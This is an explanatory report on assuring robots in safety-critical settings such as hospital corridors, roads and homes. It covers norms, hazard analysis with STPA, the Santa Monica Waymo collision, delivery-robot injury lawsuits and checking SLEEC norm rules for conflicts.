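# Assuring robots in safety-critical settings: following norms and anticipating long interactions with people

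## The robots, the people around them and the terms used

Robot assurance means showing, with evidence, that a robot will behave safely where people intend to use it. Industrial robotics long did much of this simply by keeping robots and people on opposite sides of a barrier. Robots now drive on public roads, carry meals along pavements and specimens through hospitals, and a few have begun folding towels in private homes. Many of the people they meet have had no training and did not choose the encounter, and they react to what the robot does. Assuring such a robot therefore requires showing that it follows the norms of the place and that its software can anticipate how an encounter will unfold.

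A setting is safety-critical when a malfunction or bad decision there can injure or kill someone. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) follows the usage of machinery safety, in which harm means physical injury or damage to health, and risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. A hazard is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm. For example, a delivery robot standing still might be a hazard in front of a fire exit but not in an empty corridor.

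### Where the robots are

The robots on the roads are cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has roughly 4,000 of them and aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). In November 2026, Waymo carried paying passengers with no driver aboard in 15 US metropolitan areas, Tesla in eight and Amazon's Zoox in one, according to a German investors' page, *Robotaxis in den USA* (2026).

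Pavement robots are much smaller, typically squat four-wheeled boxes with a locked compartment for food. *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (The Business Times, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate that about 5,000 of them make deliveries in the United States, mostly without incident. The article also describes robots that clogged walkways or collided with trucks and trains, and passers-by who kicked robots over. Some robots blocked ambulances, which can cause serious harm even if the robot touches no one.

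In hospitals, robots take specimens to laboratories and move empty beds between floors (PYMNTS, *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*, 2026). Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm, has worked in more than 25 hospitals over five years, according to its maker, Diligent Robotics (2026). The company's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, describes the hallways as tight spaces full of fast-moving people, doors and carts, and concedes that the first model "often had to move conservatively". Patients also tolerate less force than other people. Pagliarani and colleagues give the extreme example of a robot working near a premature infant's head or airway, where force limits drawn from healthy adults would be no guide. Evidence on robots in the care of older people comes mostly from research. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* cites a 2025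 review of 41 studies that found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety.

Factories hold far more robots than hospitals do. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the stock at a record 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Traditional factory robots weld, load or stack according to fixed rules. Humanoids are newer and still few. About 7,000 were sold worldwide in 2025, many to research institutions or companies gathering training data, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Some weigh close to 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone nearby. Mint reported that humanoids made by Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts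 factory. BMW added barriers and partitions for its own humanoid pilot.

Homes have no such barriers. More than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in them, but these are low and light. The robotics company Figure has tested a humanoid that tidies living rooms, folds towels and makes beds. Market Business News reports that it completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were not used in its training, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The completion rate measures competence and does not show where the robot left the toys in the other 44% of trials, or whether a child was nearby.

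### Norms, dynamic interaction and discomfort

A norm is a shared expectation about what one should do in a situation, whether written into law or just understood. A speed limit is a norm, and so is letting people out of a lift before getting in. Norms can require much more than avoiding contact. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI models understand norms of physical behaviour, gives the example of a robot with a dangerous cutting tool. The robot should not use the tool at all while people are present, rather than just pause when someone touches it.

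Written rules cover only part of this. In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) give the example of a driverless car joining a motorway. The obvious requirement is that the car should not collide with anything, and the surest way to meet it is to wait until no other vehicle is near. On a busy road, the car would then hardly ever join. They also suggest that driving cultures may differ around the world because drivers in each place have adapted to one another over many encounters. If so, evidence that a car follows local driving norms in one city is weaker evidence that it will do so in another.

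Merging is a dynamic interaction, an encounter in which each party keeps adjusting to what the other has just done. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, studied such encounters with a simple computer game. One participant controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle, both heading for the same crossing, and either could speed up or slow down at any moment. Players lost points for changing speed and earned points for crossing first. A collision wiped out both scores and brought a penalty, which was heavier for the pedestrian. Across 3,456 games between 96 people, the best results came when one player held a steady speed and the other accelerated through. In weaker games both accelerated before one gave way, and when neither gave way they collided. Accelerating therefore helped when the other player had already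 settled into yielding, but caused a crash when they had not. Because participants risked only points, they may have been bolder than people at a real crossing.

Discomfort is fear, stress or annoyance that a robot causes without touching anyone. It matters for safety partly because it can lead to injury. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a close, rapid approach can startle people involuntarily, and a startled person may fall or step into traffic. Discomfort also needs to be measured separately. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment with a robot named HERB whose movements revealed its goal early. People worked out the goal in 33% less time but felt no safer. The survey also covers a method that adjusts a robot arm's safety margin to the uncertainty in predicted hand movements. The method cut intrusions into the safety zone about tenfold, but its developers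 did not measure how safe people felt.

### The hospital corridor, an invented example

In this invented case, a delivery robot with a mass of 100 kg is driving at 1 m/s along a hospital corridor 2.4 m wide. A patient with a walking frame is coming towards it.

At one metre per second, a little below ordinary walking pace, the 100 kg robot has a kinetic energy of ½ × 100 × 1² = 50 joules, about that of a 5 kg weight after a fall of one metre. Pagliarani and colleagues list other factors that affect how a collision would harm the patient: the shape of the contact, the part of the body exposed and the person's capacity to recoil. Someone leaning on a frame can hardly recoil. The patient may be more likely to be injured without a collision, by falling while hurrying out of the way or twisting to see where the robot is going.

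Several norms apply, most of them unwritten. The robot should let the patient choose which side to take, and it should not press the patient against the wall or take a pause for breath as permission to squeeze past.

### Seconds, minutes and months

A robot's time horizon is how far ahead its software works out the consequences of its actions. In the corridor, the shortest useful horizon is a few seconds, long enough to cover the whole pass. If the software looks only one second ahead, driving on at full speed appears safe until the robot has almost reached the patient, who may already have swerved by then.

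Other consequences take minutes to appear and carry over from one task to the next. Suppose the robot gets past politely, makes its delivery and parks against the handrail to wait for another job. This causes no problem while nobody is near, but ten minutes later the patient comes back, tired, and needs the rail, and the robot is in the way.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that over months of interaction with a robot, people's abilities improve or deteriorate, and that people grow less cautious around machines as they get used to them, taking shortcuts and leaving less room. A clearance that suited a patient who was new to the robot and wary of it may be too small by the tenth week. They also mention fatigue, which differs between morning and evening, so short and long timescales are not sharply divided. An afternoon of trials can cover hundreds of passes in a corridor, but it cannot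 provide evidence of how a patient will behave after three months with the robot.

### From sensor data to movement

As the robot moves, it repeatedly runs a chain of processing that turns sensor data into wheel movements. First, perception software turns camera pixels and the cloud of points from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into objects with positions and speeds, such as a patient with a walking frame approaching slowly. Memory holds the map and things the sensors no longer detect, such as a patient who has just gone behind a linen trolley or a wet-floor sign ten metres back. Planning uses perception and memory to choose a course of action, for instance to slow down, keep right and wait. Control converts that choice into motor commands and corrects them when a wheel slips. Mistakes in one step carry over to later steps. If perception labels the patient and walking frame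 as a trolley, planning may choose a course that is suitable for passing a trolley but not a patient.

Engineers traditionally wrote or tuned each of these stages separately. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, have changed that. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the roles they play. In perception, foundation models let a robot recognise objects that nobody listed in advance. In planning, a language model can break a request such as "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into skills the robot already has, like moving to a place and grabbing an object. A vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements, without a separate plan.

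These models make robots more flexible in places that no programmer could describe completely, but Kim and colleagues report that they remain brittle in conditions unlike their training. They can detect objects that are not there, misjudge spatial relations, and produce confidence estimates that do not match their accuracy. The models that turn images directly into movement also expose few intermediate results, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether the robot misperceived the scene or chose badly. Their commands can each look reasonable but add up to an unsafe path by gradually using up the clearance.

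Operators are adopting these models anyway. Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 pavement robots, had relied on hand-coded navigation and on remote supervisors who step in when a robot has trouble. Its new foundation model uses lidar and cameras to detect social cues and adapt the robot's path. Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides* reports the company's claim that the model cut human interventions by a third and raised speed in crowded places by more than 50%. Both figures measure efficiency, and a city official would also want to know how the higher speed affected pedestrians.

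### Three kinds of safety

Kim and colleagues divide the safety of such robots into action safety, decision safety and human-centred safety.

Action safety means keeping the robot's movement within set limits, so that it doesn't collide with anything, bend a joint past its range or use excessive force. A robot acts safely in this sense if it wipes a kitchen table without knocking into the person sitting there. Engineers understand these limits fairly well and have mathematical methods for enforcing them.

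Decision safety concerns whether an action makes sense given the kinds of things it involves. A robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove, however gently its arm moves. A limit on force or distance cannot prevent that mistake, because the danger comes from putting the toy and the stove together.

Human-centred safety is about whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over sustained interaction. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of an assistive arm that approaches with a cup, where the person cannot tell whether it will hand the cup over or set it down. Even if the movement is smooth and either choice is sensible, the person may reach at the wrong moment and spill hot tea.

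The three kinds of safety overlap. Kim and colleagues count pouring coffee too fast as a failure of decision safety, although speed is a property of movement, apparently because judging the right speed requires knowing that the liquid is coffee. They place norms under human-centred safety, yet expect a check on the robot's plans to catch norm violations along with other bad decisions. The division is more useful as a checklist than as a way to classify failures. In the corridor, the robot must not hit the frame, must not choose the side where the patient is holding the rail, and must show early enough which way it is going. A robot that met any two of these requirements could still cause the patient to fall. Kim and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism covers all three kinds, and they argue for safeguards separate from the foundation model.

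### What assurance can establish

Assurance, more exactly, is justified confidence that a system meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues group the techniques into four, from the most exhaustive to the least:

- synthesis, in which software generates the robot's controller automatically from the specification;
- formal verification, which proves at design time that a model of the system meets the specification, or finds a counterexample;
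- runtime monitoring, which checks the specification while the robot operates and can trigger a shutdown or a switch to a safe mode;
- testing, in simulation or the real world, which gives no formal guarantee but copes with the most complex and realistic systems.

They recommend a combination, since the exhaustive techniques work only on simplified models. An engineer might prove that the corridor robot never touches a patient who walks in a straight line below a certain speed. The proof would be sound but would not cover a patient who stumbles sideways. Writing the assumption down at least shows everyone the limits of the guarantee. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, must justify that assumption.

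Specifications are easiest to write for action safety, where positions, speeds and forces describe most of what matters, and much harder to write for human-centred safety. Kress-Gazit and colleagues observe that the physical state of the robot and the person does not capture requirements such as respecting a social norm, and that no model of a "typical" human exists.

A developer also cannot fill the gap by pointing to satisfied users. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish trust, a person's attitude that shifts with experience and context, from trustworthiness, the degree to which a system's body, behaviour and signals support appropriate reliance by users and bystanders. A patient who has stopped watching the robot trusts it. Whether the robot deserves that trust is a separate question, and it matters more because the patient is no longer watching.

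## Finding the hazards of a whole encounter

A patient who has stopped watching the delivery robot depends on it both to follow the norms of the corridor and to anticipate how the two of them will pass each other. The robot needs both abilities, however strict its rules or good its predictions. Imagining four versions of the robot shows what goes wrong when it has only one.

### Four robots in one corridor

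Suppose the patient is walking at 0.5 m/s with her frame, close to the handrail, which she grips whenever she stops to rest. Each robot comes towards her at 1 m/s on the same side of the corridor.

A robot with neither ability drives straight at her until a sensor detects an obstacle half a metre ahead, then stops abruptly. Even if it never touches her, she has watched 100 kg of machinery approach without slowing and may have lurched out of its way before it stopped.

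A robot with norms but no foresight has good rules: give way to patients, and never force anyone away from the handrail. But its software checks only whether the robot is breaking them now. When the robot is four metres away, the patient is still beside the rail, so the software finds no violation and the robot keeps going. The software detects a violation only when she has turned into the middle of the corridor. The robot then stops where it is, against the rail she needs.

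Foresight without norms can be worse. Suppose the software has correctly learned from thousands of passes that patients who see the robot coming move aside within about two seconds. The planner then calculates that continuing at full speed will avoid contact and save time. Improving the prediction does not help, because the more reliably the software predicts that people will yield, the less reason the planner has to slow down. Accelerating was advantageous for the same reason in Yang and colleagues' crossing game.

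With both abilities, the robot predicts that she will have to leave the rail if it stays on course, and rejects that course because of the norm. It moves to the other side and slows down while still five metres away. Then it waits until she has gone by, even if she stops halfway to catch her breath.

A designer could make the planner penalise hurrying a patient, or add a rule that the robot must start giving way at five metres. Both designs are sensible, but each still relies on both norms and foresight. The penalty comes from a norm, and the five metres come from a prediction of how fast patients walk, which will be wrong for someone in a powered wheelchair. Driving very slowly would reduce the need for foresight, though the robot would then obstruct the corridor for longer.

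People who live alongside such robots also seem to want both. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents found it acceptable for a robot to overtake them in a hallway as long as it did so safely and did not push them aside. The study also recommends that the robot approach calmly, so that residents notice it before it unpleasantly surprises them. A robot can do this only if its software estimates when a resident will notice it. A therapist in the study wanted residents to be able to lean on the robot, which creates another hazard, because a leaning resident could fall if the robot drove off.

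### A hazard analysis that includes timing

In three of the four corridor encounters, the patient could fall even though no part of the robot had broken. Older hazard analysis methods can miss such cases. Fault tree analysis, for example, works back from an accident to the failures that could have caused it. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods that focus mainly on failing components.

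System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a control problem. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as an injured patient, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what each command acts on, and what feedback returns. After looking for unsafe commands, the analyst works out scenarios that explain how each could arise or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

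The *STPA Handbook* defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Its main example is an aircraft's automatic brakes. Braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during a normal takeoff, so an analyst cannot judge the brake command without its context. A controller can act unsafely in four ways: failing to give a needed command, giving a command it should not, giving a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or ending a command too soon or continuing it too long.

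The corridor robot's command to wait looks like the safest one it has. Here is one unsafe case of each type:

| Type | The command to wait, in context | How the patient could come to harm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The patient is approaching along the rail and the robot keeps driving on the same side | She leaves the rail to get out of its way and falls | Give way to anyone using the rail |
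| Wrongly given | The robot stops against the stretch of rail she is about to reach | She has to walk round it without support | Wait only where the rail stays clear |
| Given at the wrong time | The robot begins to stop when she is a metre away and has already started to turn | She twists and loses her balance | Begin to stop while the gap is at least 3.5 m |
| Stopped too soon | She pauses for breath beside the robot and it sets off again | It startles her or catches the frame | Hold the wait until she is clear of the robot |

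The figure of 3.5 m is the sum of three distances. If the robot slows at 0.5 m/s², it needs two seconds and one metre to stop from 1 m/s. The patient, walking at 0.5 m/s, also covers a metre in that time. If the designers want her to have three more seconds after the robot has stopped, she covers another 1.5 m, which brings the total to 3.5 m. For a patient who walks at 0.8 m/s, the total is 5 m. In the aircraft example, the handbook leaves the corresponding time limit "TBD" (to be determined), and someone must later set and justify it.

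STPA also helps an analyst find missing information. Following the handbook, the analyst identifies what information a controller needs to give each command correctly, and what feedback could provide it. An aircraft's brake controller needs the wheels' speed to detect skidding. The corridor robot needs to distinguish a patient who is standing still because she has finished passing from one who is resting partway. Her speed is zero in both cases, so the software must also track her position relative to the robot and keep the pass marked as unfinished while she rests.

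Stefanakos and colleagues applied STPA to MammoBot, a research prototype of a hospital robot, at the design stage. Its two arms hold up patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when radiation prevents staff from doing so. The researchers mapped the procedure with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives before looking for hazards. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state. After the X-rays, for instance, the arms go slack for comfort during the few seconds before carers take over. If they did so before the carers were ready, the patient could slump. The design therefore makes the robot's movements and the X-ray exposure depend on conditions such as a verified posture and the radiographer's approval, so that safety relies less on people's timing.

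Stefanakos and colleagues combined STPA with SHARD, in which analysts consider whether each service the robot provides could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. SHARD is good at finding errors such as excessive force. Its list has no separate entry for duration, so an analyst using it alone might overlook the robot that stops waiting too soon. Both methods depend on the analyst's imagination, and someone who has never watched a patient rest in a corridor may not think to include that situation. Neither method estimates how often a hazard will occur.

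### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked fast, but the dispute is about whether it should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. At about 8:30 a.m. it turned left and drove north past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, walked to its front and crossed quickly behind a large Chevrolet Suburban. The car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph, struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries.

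Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. With steady braking, these speeds are related by

v² = u² − 2ad

where u is the speed when braking starts, v the speed at impact, a the deceleration and d the distance covered while braking. Putting in 17 and 6 mph gives 2ad = 289 − 36 = 253. A car that brakes equally hard over the same distance will stop in time if u² is no more than 253, which means approaching at about 16 mph or less. The speeds are approximate, and changing the 17 by half a mile per hour moves the threshold by about the same amount.

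The calculation assumes that the slower car would have been at the same point when the girl appeared, and that she would have taken the same path. It probably understates the benefit of a lower speed. A slower car travels less far before its brakes engage, which leaves more distance for braking. The slower car would also have reached the girl later. She was crossing from the car's left and had almost reached its right side, so she might have had time to get out of its way.

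The speed limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet (12 m) before the point of impact, a distance that takes 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. At 15 mph the robotaxi would have needed only 89% of the braking distance to stop. This does not show that it broke the law, since it was well under the 25 mph limit that then applied. But it still had reason to drive slowly, because children were getting out of cars and it had itself just stopped outside the school.

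Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo does not name the model in that statement, but its earlier work used one called NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested NIEON and Waymo's system on 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and the modelled human prevented 10. To isolate the last-second response, the researchers started the modelled human at the approach speed that Waymo's system had chosen in each case. They say the test does not cover how well a driver avoids getting into a conflict.

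If the Santa Monica comparison worked the same way, the modelled human was also doing 17 mph. Suppose the human brakes as hard as the car but starts later. The human hits the girl at 14 mph, so braking reduces the square of the speed by only 289 − 196 = 93, compared with 253 for the car. The delay accounts for the difference of 160, or about 9.4 for each mile per hour of approach speed. To stop in time from a speed of u mph, this driver needs u² + 9.4u to be no more than 253, so u can be at most about 12. A human who had slowed to about 12 mph on seeing the queue would therefore have avoided the collision despite reacting later than the car.

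The real disagreement is over whether a careful driver would have slowed that much. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a child stepping out between vehicles at school drop-off is an ordinary event that a competent driver prepares for. He raises the same question about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a driver who had seen someone park might have slowed down or moved over. Koopman told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

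In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a model that could help answer Koopman's objection. The model, ReD, is a reference driver that Waymo developed with Delft University of Technology, and it can represent slowing down early as well as emergency braking. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) tests the approach on a braking car ahead, an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane and a car that fails to yield at a junction, but not on a child hidden behind a parked or queuing vehicle. To meet Koopman's objection, such a model would have to set its own speed as it approaches the school.

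Investigators have not settled the matter, and the NTSB's account of March 2026 gives no probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation five days after the collision. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, as well as what the car did after the impact. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*). That may affect legal blame, but a robot near a school still has to allow for children who do this.

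NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children, and requested video from the 30 seconds before contact, but the public copy of Waymo's reply leaves the answers blank. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, published on 9 November, mentioned the Santa Monica investigation without reporting an outcome.

STPA makes the disagreement easier to state. Waymo defends the command to brake hard, which the car gave promptly once it detected the girl. NHTSA is asking whether the car failed to give an earlier command, to slow down before anyone was visible. A hazard analysis that began when the girl appeared would have left out that earlier command.

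### Injuries involving delivery robots

Two lawsuits reported in 2026 allege that delivery robots injured people. Neither report describes a court finding.

The older incident took place in 2023 at Arizona State University. KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck, injured by a food delivery robot* (2026) cites a campus police report that a robot made by Starship knocked down a 73-year-old parking attendant and struck her several times. According to the report, she had waited for the robot to cross in front of her and was walking behind it when it reversed. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) describes her complaint, which alleges negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The police report was written at the time and is stronger evidence than the complaint, but it does not establish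 why the robot reversed or whether it had a defect.

If the account is right, the attendant let the robot go first and then carried on, as people normally do when someone crosses their path. Reversing can be safe, but this robot reversed just after she had good reason to think it had finished passing. KJZZ reports that Arizona law gives delivery robots the same rights and responsibilities as pedestrians and requires operators to carry liability insurance of up to $100,000. Treating robots like pedestrians doesn't settle how a robot should show that it is about to back up.

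In the other case, a Jersey City cyclist, Conor Shannon, says a robot drove into him while he was riding. News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'* (2026) reports that he broke his shoulder and injured his head. The robot's maker, Avride, declined to discuss the incident because of the lawsuit, but told News 12 that its robots operate "in strict accordance with traffic laws". Even if they do, traffic laws are only the written norms, and a robot can obey them all without anticipating where a cyclist will be two seconds later.

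News 12 also reports that a train destroyed a robot stuck on a Florida railway line in January 2026, and that another robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago in March. These are examples of hazards an analyst should consider, but they cannot be used to estimate how common injuries are. That would require a count of all injuries, the distance the robots travelled and the number of people they met.

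### How discomfort leads to injury

Such a count could still miss people whom the robot never touched. When a delivery robot blocks a narrow pavement or comes uncomfortably close, a pedestrian may step into the road to get past. If a car then hits the pedestrian, the police will probably record a collision between a car and a person, and the report may not mention the robot. An operator that searches its own records for contacts will also miss the event. It would have to search for people leaving the pavement as its robots approached.

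An analyst can include discomfort in STPA from the start. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) adapts each step of the method to cover psychological harm. It divides psychological safety into trust, perceived control, predictability and perceived support. Perceived support is whether people feel that the vehicle keeps them informed and would help if something went wrong. The analyst then considers the person's state of mind as part of the context of each command, along with the state of the vehicle and its surroundings.

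They also propose rating how severe a psychological harm would be, using questionnaires and measurements such as heart rate and gaze. So far they have demonstrated the method on only one scenario, with someone inside a driverless car, and they have not yet shown that these measurements can support a reliable rating. A pedestrian on a pavement would be harder to assess than a passenger, since nobody can ask every passer-by to fill in a questionnaire. The basic change is still useful in the corridor, because a wait that is long enough for most patients may be too short for one whom the robot startled that morning.

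People can also come to harm because they stop paying attention to a robot. An assistive robot at home might notice that someone has left the cooker on but be unable to turn it off, so it has to warn the user and rely on them to act. *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, a 2019 position paper by Menon and Holthaus, uses the term social credibility for a robot's social effectiveness, which it can gain or lose through its behaviour. The University of York's assurance guidance, *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, explains that a robot that behaves inappropriately can lead the user to ignore its prompts or switch it off, so its warnings no longer work. The guidance compares this with a speed warning system in cars that drivers found irritating and wanted to be able to turn off, even though they agreed that it would be helpful.

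The Hertfordshire researchers then tested part of this chain. In an appendix to the guidance, Menon describes a study of 30 people in the Robot House, a four-bedroom home that the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments. Participants sat at a table and tried to solve as many Sudoku puzzles as they could in a set time. While they worked, either a socially credible robot or one that openly violated social norms alerted them to hazards in the house. The time limit gave participants a reason to ignore interruptions, so the robot's credibility could affect whether they responded to its alerts.

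The results pointed in the expected direction. The University of Hertfordshire's *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions* concludes that users are more likely to believe a robot about a safety-critical situation if they consider it socially intelligent. But in *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian call the study preliminary and report only an "indicative trend". The study supports treating a robot's bad manners as a possible cause of failed warnings, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. A single session also cannot show whether people would switch the robot off after living with it for months.

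According to the University of York's summary of the project, hazard analyses do not usually consider the social effects of assistive robots. STPA can include them. The *STPA Handbook* distinguishes control from obedience, since people and machines may fail to carry out a command, and it includes the reasons for such failures in the analysis. For the robot at home, the command is a spoken warning that the user must carry out. The analyst should therefore ask what happens if the user does not respond, and whether the robot can detect this. If the cooker is still on a minute later, the robot could repeat the warning or call a carer.

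However, more warnings do not always make a robot safer, because each needless one gives the user another reason to switch the robot off, and it cannot warn them about anything while it is off.

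## Writing norms as rules and checking them for conflicts

An assistive robot at home should warn its user about the cooker, but it should also avoid interrupting them needlessly. Such requirements come from different people. A doctor may want the robot to call for help after any fall, a lawyer may want it to respect a user who refuses help, and a fire officer may want an immediate call when there is smoke. Each request is reasonable, but the robot may eventually face a situation where two of them conflict. Designers can find many of these conflicts in advance if they write the norms in a language precise enough for software to check.

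One such language covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process for using it. The developers list the robot's capabilities, draw up rules with the people concerned, check the rules for faults, build them into the robot, and verify that the design obeys them. They can return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem. If they still cannot complete a stage, they cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome because it prevents harm.

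### From capabilities to rules

The worked example is ALMI, a research project in which a mobile robot with an arm supports someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The project team worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two tasks. The robot helps to cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls emergency support after a fall or when there is a fire.

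The first stage lists what the robot can perceive and do. Some capabilities raise normative problems. For example, a camera that can recognise a fall can also film a visitor. Norms make other capabilities necessary, so a robot that can tell when its user is unwell also needs a way to summon someone. The SLEEC language distinguishes events, which happen at an instant, from measures, which the robot can read whenever it needs them. Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase one, so `HumanOnFloor` is an event and `humanAssents`, which records whether the user agrees to a call, is a measure.

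In the second stage, ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others turn general principles into rules. A robot cannot observe a user's autonomy, so they choose something it can observe as a stand-in, such as the user's assent, and link that to a capability such as speech recognition. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) automates part of this work by using fixed templates to translate a model of the system's goals into SLEEC rules. Choosing the stand-in still takes human judgement, because a user with dementia might say no out of confusion and the robot would record a refusal.

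A rule names a trigger and a response, often with a time limit. ALMI's mealtime rule reads `when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`. The part beginning with "unless" is a defeater, a stated circumstance in which the rule does not apply or another response replaces the usual one. If a defeater gives no response of its own, the rule simply lapses. The three ALMI rules are:

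| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mealtime | `MealTime` | `InformUser` within 10 minutes | the user is occupied: remind them later |
| Smoke | `SmokeDetectorAlarm` | `CallEmergencySupport` within 2 minutes | (no defeater) |
| Fall | `HumanOnFloor` | `CallEmergencySupport` within 4 minutes | the user does not assent: make no such call for 4 minutes |

A defeater can have a defeater of its own. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, discuss a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. It should open them unless the user is undressed, in which case it should explain why it will not, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them after all. Everyday "unless" is ambiguous, so they give it an exact meaning. "P unless Q, in which case R" becomes

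(¬Q → P) ∧ (Q → R)

In words, if Q is false then P must hold, and if Q is true then R must hold. The curtain rule then splits into three non-overlapping cases: dressed, undressed but calm, and undressed and highly distressed. Software can work out what the robot must do in each.

### The fall and the fire

Suppose the ALMI robot finds its user on the floor and asks whether to call for help, and the user says no. The fall rule now forbids the call for four minutes. One minute later the smoke alarm sounds, and the smoke rule requires the call within two minutes.

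```
Minute        0      1      2      3      4      5
Fall rule     [===== call forbidden ======]
Smoke rule           [= call due ==]
```

The whole period in which the robot must call lies inside the period in which it must not, so it has to break one of the rules. More generally, if the alarm sounds s minutes after the fall, the call is due by minute s + 2, while the ban lasts until minute 4. The robot has no permitted moment to call if s + 2 is less than 4, which means that the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by calling between minutes 4 and 5, but the ban has still delayed a fire call by a minute. (These figures follow the printed rule. The accompanying text describes a ban of three minutes.)

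Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. This leaves the robot at least a minute to call whenever the alarm follows the fall.

The repair can fail when the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at noon, giving the robot until 12:02 to call. At 12:01:30 it has not yet called, and the user falls and refuses help. The new ban lasts until 12:02:30, so the robot cannot call in time without breaking it. A robot that called within a minute of every alarm would avoid this conflict, but neither rule requires this. Even when the rules do not conflict, the robot may have to wait up to a minute to report a fire because someone declined help with a fall. A more direct rule would say that a smoke alarm cancels the ban. The robot would then have to keep checking for an alarm throughout the ban, because if it checked only when it detected the fall, it would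 miss an alarm that sounded later.

### The person who cannot answer

The fall rule has another fault, unrelated to smoke, because silence counts as refusal. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the defeater applies and the robot must not call until the four minutes are over. After that it may call, but no rule requires it to, even though a person who is unconscious after a fall may be the one who most needs an ambulance.

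The repaired rule forbids the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The developers then have to return to the first stage, because the robot now needs a way to measure responsiveness. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask "Are you okay?" and use a perception model to detect an answer.

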